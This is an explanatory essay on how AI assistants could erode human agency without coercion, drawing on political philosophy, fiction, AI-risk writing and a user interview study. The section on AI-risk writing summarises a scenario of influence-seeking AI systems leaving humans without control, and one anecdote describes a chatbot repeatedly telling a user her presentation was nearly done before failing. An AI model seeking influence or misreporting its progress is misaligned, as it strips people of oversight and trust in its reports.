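# How AI could weaken human agency and imagination without coercion

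## The idea that people could lose power without being forced

Non-coercive disempowerment is a loss of people's power over their own lives or their society that is not caused by threats, force or deception. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that AI could cause such a loss. They reason that people acquire and use their abilities by making choices and dealing with difficulties, such as working out a route, settling a quarrel or deciding which job to take. A machine that does these things well is worth using, so people use it, often with better results than they would have managed alone. They may still end up less able to run their own lives. The opposing view is that a loss nobody regrets is hardly a loss, and that handing work over is one of the main ways people become freer, because it leaves them time and attention for what they care about.

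The claim differs from two better-known fears about AI. One is that machines with goals of their own will seize control against the will of the people who built them. The other is that a government will use AI to watch its citizens and punish the disobedient. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) treats all three as separate dangers. Its eight "speculative hazards" include AI systems that seek power; "value lock-in", which a regime might achieve through surveillance and censorship; and "enfeeblement", which in the paper's account needs neither a hostile machine nor a tyrant. With enfeeblement, people have no opponent to resist, so it is harder than in a revolt or a police state to say what has gone wrong, or whether anything has.

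### Coercion, manipulation, surveillance and delegation

Coercion means using force, or a threat that makes the alternatives unacceptable, to get someone to act. A gang coerces a shopkeeper when it threatens to burn down his shop unless he pays.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often without the person noticing. A travel site manipulates visitors when it shows a countdown clock for an offer that never ends.

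Surveillance is gathering information about what people do so that someone else can know it or act on it. An employer who logs her staff's every keystroke is surveilling them even in weeks when she does not read the log.

Delegation is letting another person or a machine decide or act on one's behalf. A traveller who tells an agent to book any quiet hotel near the station has delegated the choice of hotel.

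Delegation differs from the others because it normally starts with the person who delegates. Most of it is harmless, and modern life would be impossible without it. It can also occur together with the others. A company may manipulate its customers into delegating more than they meant to, or may hold a power over them that it never uses, which philosophers call domination. The claim about non-coercive disempowerment is that people could lose something by delegating even when none of the others is involved.

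### Mara's case

Someone may dislike an AI assistant only because it makes mistakes, because the company running it can record what users ask, or because its maker earns money by steering people towards certain purchases. Real AI products rarely offer delegation without problems like these. An invented case can remove them, so that readers can consider whether they object to delegation itself.

Mara has an ordinary job and an AI assistant. The assistant gives her correct facts and usually predicts correctly what will suit her. It runs on her own device and doesn't report to anyone, so no company or government learns anything through it. It never deceives her or presses her to use it more. She can switch it off whenever she likes, without penalty.

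At first she lets the AI plan her meals and her routes across town. Later it writes her personal messages, first thanks and apologies, then a letter of condolence. When she grows restless at work, she asks it which job to take and accepts the one it recommends. In the fifth year she asks it what to aim for in the next decade. Each step is her own idea, and she takes it because the earlier ones went well.

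Mara's case is a thought experiment, and it does not require believing that such an assistant will exist or that many people would go as far as she does. It helps sort the possible objections to AI assistants. If Mara has lost nothing that matters, critics should focus on spying, error and manipulation, which better products and laws could in principle remove. If she has lost something, removing those faults would not be enough, because a private, honest and accurate product could still do harm.

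There is a good case that Mara has lost nothing. She eats better than she did, arrives on time and has hours to spare. The rich have long employed cooks, secretaries and advisers, and people don't think of them as powerless. Mara's case is harder because her delegation goes further. People usually hand over the cooking so they can do something else, but by the fifth year Mara is asking the assistant what that something else should be. The stipulation that the assistant is accurate is also harder to apply here. A route is accurate if it gets her there, but advice about how to spend a decade has no such simple test, because it will help form the person who later judges whether it was good.

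### Comfort with and without a ruler

The worry is much older than computers. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Tocqueville asked what sort of despotism democratic nations had to fear. He expected their rulers to be guardians rather than tyrants, and admitted that he could find no name for this kind of despotism. He pictured a crowd of people, all equal and each absorbed in private pleasures, and above them "an immense and tutelary power" that provides for their security, supplies their needs and manages their main concerns. He wrote that this power would resemble a parent's if it prepared people for adulthood, but that it keeps them in childhood.

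He argued that control over minor affairs frustrates people every day until they stop using their will at all, while having to obey on a few important occasions only reminds them now and then that they are not free. He was therefore inclined to think freedom less necessary in great things than in little ones, if people could be sure of having one without the other. He thought elections would not solve the problem, because people who have stopped managing their own affairs gradually lose "the faculties of thinking, feeling, and acting for themselves", and then choose their rulers badly as well.

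Mara, too, began with meals and routes, and on Tocqueville's reasoning those early steps may matter more than they seem to. But the parallel is imperfect, because he was reasoning from what he had seen of politics and had no way to test the mechanism. The daily subjection he described also had a ruler behind its comforts, an elected state whose network of "small complicated rules" seldom forces people to act but constantly restrains them. The remedies in his next chapter (elected local bodies, private associations, a free press, independent courts) are mostly defences against that state, but Mara has no state to defend against, at least where her assistant is concerned.

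*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes a society with almost no ruler. People live alone in identical underground rooms, where the Machine supplies food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. A Central Committee announces changes, but Forster says it no more causes them than the kings of an earlier age caused wars. It yields to pressures whose origin nobody knows. Even the technicians each understand only part of the Machine. When the Committee abolishes the respirators needed to visit the earth's surface, people accept it quietly, since hardly anyone wanted to go. When the Machine begins to fail, they complain about the spoiled music and the stinking bath water but get used to both, and they die when it stops altogether.

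The society in Forster's story still uses force, however. It punishes disobedience with "Homelessness", which means exposure to the outer air and death. It kills newborns who seem likely to grow too strong, and the Committee refuses to let Kuno, the one rebel the reader comes to know, become a father. In Forster's story, then, no ruler plans the loss of power, but violence still accompanies it. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, reads the story as a comment on people's shrinking ability to imagine and share an alternative reality. In an exchange that supports this reading well, Kuno tells his mother Vashti that he reached the surface by a way of his own. The phrase means nothing to her until he repeats it, and then she is shocked.

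In Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), rulers keep people content for the sake of stability. His 1946 foreword describes an efficient totalitarian state in which political bosses and their managers control people "who do not have to be coerced, because they love their servitude". Producing that love requires infant conditioning, drugs, a caste system and, in the long run, selective breeding. According to NYU's summary of the novel, one of the rulers, the World Controller, explains why contentment is more important than freedom or truth.

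Readers often contrast *Brave New World* with George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), in which the state rules by terror. Huxley drew the contrast himself in an October 1949 letter to Orwell, reprinted in Letters of Note's *1984 v a brave new world*, predicting that rulers would come to find conditioning and hypnosis more efficient than "clubs and prisons". In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) wrote that Orwell's state controls people almost entirely through fear of punishment, while his own uses rewards and "nearly non-violent manipulation".

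The media critic Neil Postman concluded from this that in Huxley's vision "no Big Brother is required". Postman is right that nobody has to terrorise Huxley's citizens, but somebody has to manufacture and condition them. The novel is therefore a poor model for Mara, whom nobody conditioned. Huxley's later book is closer to her situation because it describes "impersonal forces", above all over-population, that push societies towards the world of the novel. Even there, he adds that commercial and political organisations are deliberately speeding up the process.

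### How the idea entered writing on AI risk

In his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he thought AI was more likely to cause a slow failure than the stereotypical one, in which a powerful, malicious AI takes its creators by surprise. He traced the slow failure to the difference between goals that are easy and hard to measure. It is easier to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, and easier to increase their wealth on paper than their actual control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap because it improves by trial and error against a measurable target. In his scenario, companies, police forces and legislatures pursue measurable substitutes for their goals with growing power, until the substitutes no longer match what people wanted. Meanwhile, people do get richer for a time, and thoughtful observers disagree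 about whether anything is wrong. There may never be a moment when everybody sees that something is. Eventually human reasoning no longer has any real influence on where society goes, an outcome Christiano called "going out with a whimper".

The essay gave AI researchers a picture of people losing control without anyone planning it. That picture still involves some coercion, because Christiano expected the measurable substitutes to lead to manipulated consumers, misled voters and coerced citizens. The second half, about systems that seek influence for themselves and then break down suddenly, is even closer to the old story of revolt.

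The word "enfeeblement", which the computer scientist Stuart Russell used in *Human Compatible* (2019), comes closer to describing what happens to Mara. According to the summary in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026), Russell feared that people would gradually lose the knowledge and know-how needed to maintain their civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He thought the remedy had to be cultural as well as technical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines the term more broadly, as people becoming physically or mentally weaker through "assistance or interference from AI systems". It proposes regularly measuring abilities such as attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory, so that a general decline would be noticed.

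Hendrycks and Mazeika describe enfeeblement as the erosion of know-how that happens when people delegate a growing number of important functions to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself. They compare the result to the film *WALL-E* and propose an economic mechanism. As AI does more kinds of work faster and more cheaply, organisations cede control to it to keep up. The workers it displaces find it hard to return, and people in general have little reason to learn anything difficult. The paper calls the ceding of control voluntary, and nobody does threaten the organisations, but a firm that must automate or fail has much less freedom to choose than Mara has.

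More recent works describe the same pattern and stress how sensible each step looks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument about weak incentives to learn and adds that people in this condition would no longer have effective control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes enfeeblement to an accumulation of "individually rational choices". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes "accumulated delegation", in which reasonable decisions together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and revise goals. Unlike looser versions of the argument, it does not treat a machine doing a job that a person used to do as a catastrophe. The existential worry begins only when people have permanently lost the means to change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a step-by-step loss of this kind across the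 economy, culture and the state.

These works define the danger and offer scenarios that make it plausible, but they don't measure how much power anyone has lost. They also disagree about what the loss would consist of. *ARCHES* describes weaker minds and bodies, while Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the loss of people's collective ability to govern themselves. Rousse thinks the capacity to care is most at risk, and that Russell misidentified the danger. By caring he means being struck by something as important, putting it into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and making and keeping promises with others. He argues that people who let AI draft their messages and arguments interrupt the process by which a vague concern becomes a real commitment. If he is right, Mara's trouble started with the letters, well before she asked about a job. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database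 that sorts AI risks into categories, groups several of these losses under "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people who feel disempowered, who can no longer shape a fulfilling life, or whose thinking has grown feeble.

Such conditions do not always occur together. A king with good ministers may be powerful but unable to add up a bill, a prisoner may be a brilliant mathematician, and a man may feel in command of a household that his wife runs. So the claim about Mara cannot be judged until its terms are exact, starting with what power is and whether a person can lose it when nobody else gains it. We also need to distinguish her ability to form aims and act on them from her feeling that she can, and to ask whether decisions she did not make can still express her values and whether she chooses freely from a list the assistant drew up. Anyone who says that she needed the difficulties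 she has shed must explain what they did for her. The suggestions that she can no longer picture a life the assistant has not proposed, and that a million people with similar assistants would all picture the same one, need explaining too. Her agreement, which she gave at every step, may count for less if she could not see what she was giving up or could not get it back.

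## Disempowerment: whether power can be lost when nobody takes it

A general who dissolves a parliament disempowers its members and gains the power they lose. If disempowerment always worked this way, it would require someone else to carry it out, and Mara, whose assistant serves only her, could not be disempowered by using it. Whether it always works this way depends on what power is.

### Power to and power over

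A woman who can mend a roof has the power to do it, while a landlord who can evict her has power over her. Much of twentieth-century political science concentrated on power over other people. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will in a social relationship despite resistance. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) contrasts these definitions with that of the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who noted that the word is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, "to be able", and defined power as anything that makes somebody able to do something.

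Pitkin thought these were two different concepts. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, first published in 1974, treats power over others as one kind of power to do things, namely the ability to secure other people's compliance by constraining their choices. He argues that power, in the most general sense, is the capacity to make, undergo or resist change, so people have it even while they are not using it. Power is also different from the means of exercising it, as the United States found in Vietnam, where military superiority did not amount to power. So Mara loses no power by not cooking tonight, provided she still could, and owning an excellent assistant doesn't by itself make her powerful.

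The political philosopher Peter Morriss, on whom Lukes draws, distinguished two complaints people can make about a society. One is impotence, or lacking the power to meet their own needs, and the other is domination, or being subject to the power of others. A settler alone in a forest may be unable to survive the winter although nobody rules her, while a king's favourite lives in luxury only for as long as the king likes him. Morriss thought it was a mistake to assume that powerless people must be in someone else's power. The worry about delegation is about impotence, so it is coherent even if nobody dominates the people who delegate.

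### Three accounts of freedom

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished two meanings of freedom. In the "negative" sense, a person is free to the extent that no other human being interferes with what she could otherwise do. Mara is about as free in this sense as anyone can be. If she forgets how to find her way across town, that is what Berlin called "mere incapacity", a category in which he included being unable to jump more than ten feet in the air.

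Philip Pettit, who revived an older republican idea of liberty, thinks freedom is the absence of domination, not just of interference. A slave whose kindly master lets him do as he pleases suffers no interference, but he still needs the master's permission to act. In *Just freedom*, an interview with Prospect, Pettit traces the idea to the Roman *dominus*, or master, and says that nobody can be free under another person's will, however nice that person is. Mara is free in this sense too, because her assistant's maker has no hold over her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit holds that only agents can dominate, so the assistant itself could be her master only if it were an agent. Even then, she can switch it off whenever she likes.

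Berlin's "positive" sense of freedom is self-mastery. A person who has it sets and pursues her own goals and can explain her choices by her own ideas and purposes. Here Mara's freedom is in doubt for the first time. When a friend asks why she took her new job, she can reply that the assistant recommended it and is usually right. That is a sensible reason to trust the assistant, but hardly a purpose of her own. Self-mastery is also the only one of the three that a person can lose without anyone else's involvement, since Berlin describes it as independence from "external forces of whatever kind".

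Berlin distrusted this idea because once people divide the self into a "real" part that wants the right things and an ordinary part that wants the wrong ones, they can bully a person in the name of her "real" self. He accepted that someone may know better than another person what is good for her, but he rejected the claim that she has therefore secretly chosen it. So a critic may say that Mara has lost some mastery of her life, but not that she "really" wants her assistant taken away.

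Berlin also found two distinct ideas mixed together in John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty. One is that interference is bad in itself. The other is that people should become independent, original and imaginative, and can do so only if others leave them alone. Berlin thought the connection between the two was at best empirical. He cited Mill's critic James Stephen, who argued that love of truth and fiery individualism grow at least as often in severely disciplined communities, such as those of the Scottish Calvinists. If Stephen is right, non-interference is not necessary for a strong character. Mara's case suggests that it may not be sufficient either, because her independence may fade even though nobody interferes with her.

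### The argument and its premises

The case for a loss of power without a taker runs as follows.

1. Power is the ability to bring about what one would choose.
2. Abilities lapse when people stop using them or when others stop needing them.
3. Neither process requires anyone to intend it.
4. So people can lose power that nobody has taken.

*A Broad Definition of Agential Power* defines agents' power over an outcome as the extent to which they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs, which is close to the opening premise. But that definition seems to make Mara more powerful than she was, because when she says she wants supper, she gets a plan for a better one than she would have devised.

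Lukes distinguishes power that is bound to present circumstances from power that would survive a change in them. Mara's power in present circumstances has grown, but she could do less than before if the assistant failed. Whether she has lost power overall depends on how likely such a failure is and how much the affected parts of her life matter, and Lukes argues that nobody can make such comparisons without value judgements. So the premise still holds, but it doesn't follow that people who delegate always end up with less power in total. The premise also refers to what a person "would choose", and a machine that carries out choices very well is no substitute for the ability to make them. By the fifth year, Mara is also asking for help with making choices.

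The premise about disuse is true of many abilities, though not all. A language fades after decades without practice, while people who learned to ride a bicycle as children can usually still do it. Green's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025) distinguishes deskilling, in which people forget how to do a job that a machine has taken over, from dependence on a machine for something no human could ever do, such as processing an enormous mass of data. In the second case, nobody has lost a skill. Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, calls people who set goals but have no means of reaching them without AI "enslaved masters". He offers no data, and the phrase is too strong when the dependence comes with a new ability, as it does for someone who can cross an ocean only by ship.

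People can lose power while keeping their abilities, and without anyone else gaining that power. Suppose a village relies on a ferryman until the county builds a free bridge. He can row as well as ever, but he has lost his income from rowing and can no longer win a dispute with the village by refusing to work. Nobody has acquired his bargaining power, because no single person can now stop others from crossing. Kulveit and colleagues fear something like this for humanity as a whole, once employers and governments need people's work less.

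The premise about intention is the weakest of the three. Lukes holds that people can exercise power without meaning to, and even by doing nothing. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine has exercised a power of life and death over its customers even if its scientists didn't know of the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette makers did not exercise such power before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful. By this standard, a firm that could study whether its assistant leaves people less capable, but chooses not to, cannot deny exercising power over them merely because it intended no harm.

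The argument therefore needs a case involving only one person. Suppose a hermit finds an easier path to his water and stops climbing the ridge. After ten winters he can no longer climb it, so he can't reach the next valley. He has lost a power, and there was nobody else to take it. This one case is enough to prove that power can be lost without anyone taking it. Someone can also be responsible for a loss without gaining from it, as when a neighbour's bonfire burns down a barn.

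### Does someone always gain?

People mostly use AI through products that companies own, and critics can say that describing power as lost without anyone taking it distracts attention from the companies that take it. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff described how technology companies treat human experience as free raw material. They record what people search for, where they go and what they linger over. They use some of the data to improve the service. The rest, which she called "behavioural surplus", goes into predictions of what people will do, which the companies sell to other businesses. Predictions are most reliable when the seller can help them come true, so companies also have a motive to steer behaviour. An assistant that plans its users' days and writes their letters of condolence could supply far more intimate data than a search engine does.

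Lukes's best-known idea, that power has three dimensions, makes this objection harder to answer. In the first, people prevail in an open conflict. In the second, they keep an issue from coming up for decision. In the third, they influence what others want and believe, against those others' interests, so that no conflict arises. Lukes thinks power works best when neither the people subject to it nor outside observers can easily see it. A contented user's statement that she chose her assistant freely is therefore no evidence against the objection, because a successful exercise of such power would lead her to say the same thing. Pettit's account also covers companies that behave well. A provider that can reprice, alter or withdraw a service people have come to rely on may have them in its power even if it never does so.

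This is largely right about many products on the market, but it doesn't hold in every possible case, and Lukes himself supplies much of the reply. He calls it a "paranoid fallacy" to think that whenever people are powerless, somebody stronger must have schemed to make them so. He also insists that anyone who alleges hidden power must say what people would have done without it, and look for evidence. His example is the Indian caste system, where at various times large numbers of Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, religions that proclaimed equality. Their readiness to leave when they saw a way out suggests that their earlier acceptance of their place had been an effect of power, although Lukes admits that such evidence is never conclusive.

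Researchers could look for similar evidence about AI by offering people an assistant that earns nothing from their use and collects nothing about them, then seeing whether they delegate less. If they did, the commercial product had been pushing them to delegate. If they delegated just as much, the company's influence would not explain why they delegate. Mara's case is a hypothetical example of the second result.

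### People who cannot afford to refuse

Another objection is to the word "non-coercive". A translator may use AI because her agency's rates are now too low for anyone to live on without it. Her manager never threatened her, and the agency had to match its competitors' prices. It seems almost insulting to call her delegation voluntary.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen examined a similar question in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Marxists had long claimed that workers are forced to sell their labour. A worker's freedom to turn down any particular employer doesn't refute this, because a person is forced to do something when she has no acceptable alternative, and turning down every employer may mean destitution. Defenders of capitalism had a better reply, which Cohen took seriously: some workers escape, for instance by saving up and opening a shop, as many poor immigrants to Britain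 had done.

Cohen answered with a thought experiment. Ten people are locked in a room with one key. Whoever uses it can leave, but the door will then shut for good on the others. If nobody else is trying to get out, each person is free to go. But that freedom depends on the others staying, so they are not free as a group. He thought workers were in much the same position, because there are some ways out of wage labour but not nearly enough for everyone.

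The translator's situation fits this pattern. She might survive by working for the few clients who will pay extra for a translation done by hand, but there would not be enough of them if all her colleagues tried the same. Berlin's lecture also supports the objection. He noted that a man too poor to buy a loaf is no more unfree in the negative sense than a lame man is. The poor man considers himself a victim of coercion when he believes that other people's arrangements keep him poor. Labour markets are such arrangements, and Berlin added that arrangements may have this effect "with or without the intention".

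This objection succeeds against much of what people say about AI and work. If a boss tells his staff to use AI or leave, and they have nowhere else to go, he is coercing them. If competition leaves them no acceptable alternative, they are forced even though no one has threatened them. It would be misleading to say that either group chose to delegate. But the objection is about why people start to use AI, not what using it does to them. A child whose parents make her practise the piano gains an ability under compulsion, and people can lose abilities without being forced to do anything. Mara won't lose her job if she doesn't ask AI for a dinner plan. If the translator's skills decline as well, she has suffered two harms, and a pay rise that let her refuse the software would end the compulsion without restoring her skills.

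### Misfortune without a wrongdoer

If nobody dominates Mara and nothing forces her, it may seem wrong to say that she is disempowered. Old age deprives people of the power to run upstairs, and a flood may deprive a farmer of his living, but we call these misfortunes. If a healthy man spends ten years on his sofa and can no longer climb a hill, we are more likely to call it weakness. Berlin quotes Rousseau's remark that "the nature of things does not madden us, only ill will does". In *What is political liberty?*, Berlin writes that physical and psychological obstacles to what a man wishes are not usually matters of political principle, because politics deals with deliberate arrangements between people.

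Lukes has some sympathy with this. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2012) ask when we should say that some people have power over others, and when merely that some have had good luck and others bad. In his book, Lukes suggests that if we regard powerlessness as an injustice rather than a misfortune, we do so because we believe somebody could remedy it. He wants to reserve the word "power" for agents who could have acted differently, since the point of identifying who has power is to assign responsibility.

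The political scientist Clarissa Hayward disagrees with Lukes, and they debate the question in a dialogue, *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012). The title comes from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man who has come to flatten his house with a tractor. The driver says that his orders come from the bank and the bank's come from the East, and finally suggests that there may be nobody to shoot.

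Hayward's main example is housing in American cities. From the 1930s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages only for homes in racially segregated neighbourhoods. Until the early 1960s it insured nearly a third of the country's new housing, and less than two per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans. By the time Hayward was writing, no federal agency still discriminated this way. But white homeowners still had valuable houses in suburbs that set their own taxes and building rules. By protecting the price of their homes and looking for good schools, they kept poorer black families out, whether or not they meant to. Hayward thinks this is domination even where nobody is to blame, because the constraints are social in origin, fall unequally and could be changed.

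Lukes replies that people can protest and reform such constraints without calling them power. He also worries that powerful people will blame "the system" to escape responsibility. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, cited constitutional limits on what the federal government could do, while a sheriff from Michigan sent help without waiting for the formal requests his governor wanted, because he could see people dying on television. An AI company that blamed market forces or technological progress for its users' decline would raise the same suspicion.

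Despite their dispute, the two agree that people can share political responsibility for fixing a condition that is none of their fault. This reasonably answers the objection that a loss without a wrongdoer is mere misfortune. Laws cannot prevent old age, but schools, employers and software companies can all affect how much people delegate and what they continue to practise. If many people lose abilities through these institutions' arrangements, "disempowerment" is a fair word for it, and whether anyone is to blame is a separate question.

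The answer is less convincing when applied to one person. Hayward's homebuyers face barriers they cannot remove alone, but Mara could presumably start planning her own dinners next week. If she is the only one in her position and could recover what she has lost with a little effort, "neglect" describes her early losses better than "disempowerment". "Disempowerment" fits if she cannot recover what she has lost, or if the world has changed so that hardly anyone can manage without an assistant.

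### Subjects who uphold their ruler

Étienne de La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which he probably wrote as a student in the early 1550s, describes a case that is hard to classify this way. He asked why whole peoples submit to one tyrant. He answered that they are used to servitude because they grew up in it, and that many people profit from the regime and help to keep it going. He thought force played a smaller part. He argued that the tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, so they can bring him down without attacking him, by withdrawing their support.

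A ruler of this kind gains the power his subjects give up, though he does little to take it. La Boétie's example therefore shows that people can be dominated without being coerced. They may gradually give someone power over them out of habit and convenience. If millions of people did this with an AI company, it would still dominate them, even though they had given it that power voluntarily.

But Mara differs from a willing subject. La Boétie's remedy depends on the people having kept their strength. They still plough, fight and pay taxes, though for the tyrant's benefit, and they regain all of that strength on the day they stop serving him. Mara has lent her abilities to no one, so when she switches off the assistant, she has to relearn whatever she has forgotten. La Boétie's remedy also requires the tyrant to need his subjects, which he had no reason to doubt in the sixteenth century. A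 ruler with machines to farm, fight and keep accounts for him could lose his subjects' support without much concern. Like the ferryman after the bridge opened, the people would no longer be needed, but they would still have a master.

### From a possible case to actual ones

The examples of the hermit and Mara show that the idea of losing power that nobody takes is coherent. They don't show how often this happens, or that any real use of AI is free of control by others. Those are empirical questions that need different kinds of evidence. To find out whether people have become less able, researchers must test what they can do without the assistant and compare them with similar people who never used one. To find out whether somebody has power over them, researchers must look at who can alter the system, what data it collects, what its owner earns from it, and what a user or employee would lose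 by refusing to use it.

Surveillance and loss of ability could easily occur separately. Evidence of surveillance is not evidence that people have lost abilities, and a measured decline in a skill does not show who, if anyone, has gained from it. A company's tutoring program might record everything pupils type and still leave them better at mathematics. A free program that runs on its user's own computer and sends no data to anyone might leave that person unable to write a page without it.

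## Agency: being able to act and feeling able to act

Agency is the ability to form aims and act effectively on them. In *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior* (2007), the psychologist Albert Bandura described four features of agency. People form intentions, which include plans for carrying them out. They use forethought, setting goals and anticipating the likely results of their actions. They regulate themselves by judging their actions against their own standards. They also reflect on themselves, asking whether they are up to a task, whether their thinking is sound and whether the pursuit means anything to them.

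A woman who decides to learn to swim shows all four features. She books lessons, looks forward to swimming in the sea in August, makes herself go on cold mornings, and realises after a month that she is still afraid of deep water and needs a more patient teacher. If her sister dragged her to the pool every week, she might learn just as fast, but she would exercise much less agency. *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* (Bandura, 2017) lists only three main features and puts plans and goals under forethought, but this difference matters little.

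An AI assistant can take over part of any of these components of agency. When Mara accepts its advice about a job, the assistant has done most of the forethought by working out how each job would probably go. She still reflects, but mostly on how good the assistant's earlier advice was, so she learns little about her own abilities.

### Acting through a proxy

Bandura distinguished three kinds of agency. People exercise direct agency when they act themselves, and collective agency when they pool their efforts, as strikers do. They exercise proxy agency when they get someone with more knowledge or resources to act for them, as a defendant does by hiring a lawyer. Bandura had human proxies in mind, but delegation to AI has the same structure. The user says what she wants and the AI, unlike a simple tool, works out how to get it.

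He wrote that everyone needs a mixture of all three kinds of agency to get through the day, and he did not think of proxy agency as a lesser kind. But he did think it had drawbacks. Direct control takes long practice and brings responsibility and stress, so people often hand over things they could have learned to do themselves. This may free them to develop in other ways, or it may keep them from developing abilities they need. Without those abilities, they are only as secure as their proxy is competent, powerful and well disposed. Mara's assistant is competent and does not act against her interests, so she is safe for as long as it works, but she still does not develop the abilities herself.

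A proxy also needs a goal. Bandura describes people as using proxies to secure the outcomes they desire. When Mara asks for a supper plan, she has chosen the outcome and wants the assistant to work out the means, but when she asks what to aim for over the next decade, she wants it to choose the outcome too. People ask friends and priests the same thing and remain agents, provided they weigh the answer against something they already care about. An aim as vague as "living well" leaves most of the decision to whoever fills in the details. If that is Mara's only aim and she adopts whatever the assistant recommends, she exercises agency only in choosing an adviser.

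### Feeling in control

The sense of agency is the feeling of being able to act effectively. A small child with a toy steering wheel in the back seat of her father's car may have plenty of it, especially if she turns the wheel just as the car goes round a bend. A driver who has had a bad accident may have very little, although she still drives well.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, explain why feeling able to act and being able to act can differ. According to the leading account in neuroscience, the brain predicts what a movement will do and compares the prediction with what the senses report. If they match, the person feels that she caused the result, though she is unaware of the comparison. Another theory describes a similar process in conscious thought, where people compare what happened with what they meant to happen. These mechanisms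 help an animal tell its own movements from a push, but neither checks where the intention came from or whether the result will be good for the person in ten years. If a man asks a chatbot for a wedding speech and gets a good one, the result matches his intention even if he could not have written any of it himself.

Feeling able to act still matters. Bandura thought that people's belief in their own efficacy was the foundation of agency, because those who doubt they can achieve anything give up at the first obstacle or never start. An assistant that made a timid person more confident could therefore increase her real agency, if she went on to try things and succeeded.

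### What daily users report

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and June 2025. Google funded the research and employed several of the researchers. The main participants all used a chatbot every day. Each first recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then gave an interview of about two hours at home or at work. Many went through recent chats with the interviewer. In each city, four of them also took part in another one-hour session with a friend or relative, who might see things differently. The researchers later interviewed twelve participants again to get their responses to the early conclusions.

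People most often reported a stronger sense of agency. The researchers sorted these gains into five dimensions: instrumental (getting tasks done), cognitive (thinking clearly), affective (understanding and managing feelings), relational (dealing with other people) and structural (dealing with institutions and complex systems). Liam, an American, photographed a broken door and learned the name of the part he needed. Koh, in Singapore, learned enough about autism to judge whether the clinicians treating his son were competent. Charmaine, also in Singapore, said AI had improved her writing and speaking at work, and credited it with her higher pay and the respect of male colleagues. Structural gains like Koh's were less common than the others.

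Users kept these feelings even after serious failures. Rhonda, who runs a small business, asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, leaving her to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt that AI had taken her from 60 per cent of her potential to over 80. Beacock and colleagues conclude that users cared more about how capable AI made them feel than about whether it was reliable.

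The largest gains were among people with unstable lives. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called the chatbot her personal trainer, her adviser and her "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Isaac, a young man who had felt in charge of his life since childhood, used AI often but noticed no change in his agency. If this pattern is general, the people who feel most empowered by an assistant may also have the fewest other sources of help if it fails them.

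Many participants were still uneasy. Travis was delighted with AI's help in data analysis, but he caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was getting dumb. Valerie enjoyed the longer lunches AI allowed her but feared becoming too reliant on it. Elsa, an actor in Germany, felt powerless over what AI would do to society, and few of the others felt that their personal gains gave them any say in this. Yet they did not plan to change how they used AI. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory or consist of confidence without new skills, and that AI might help people now while leaving them less able later.

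The study cannot show whether that is happening. It recruited people who already used AI in their daily lives, so it probably missed anyone who had tried a chatbot, felt diminished by it and stopped. It had no comparison group of similar people who did not use AI, and Charmaine might have won her pay rise anyway. It also did not test what participants could do without AI. The interviews are good evidence of how these users felt and why they kept using it. But if feeling capable keeps people using a product even when it lets them down, we should not expect them to feel less capable when their abilities decline.

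### Counting what an agent can bring about

Another approach ignores feelings altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a measure of control for any agent with sensors and a way of acting, such as a robot. Roughly, it asks how much difference the agent's choice of action can make to what it later senses. In symbols, empowerment is

E = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's action, S is the later state of the world as the agent senses it, and the maximum is over every way of distributing probability among the available actions. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, which equals H(S) − H(S | A). H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know which action the agent took.

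Suppose a robot on an open floor can stay where it is or step onto any of the eight squares around it, and every action works. Once we know the action we know the square, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is greatest when the robot chooses all nine actions equally often, which makes its empowerment log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. At the end of a narrow corridor the robot can only stay or back out, so its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If each action has the other's result one time in ten, its empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If a gale blows the robot to a random square whatever it does, its empowerment is zero even though it may land on any of the nine, because empowerment measures how much the robot's actions control where it lands.

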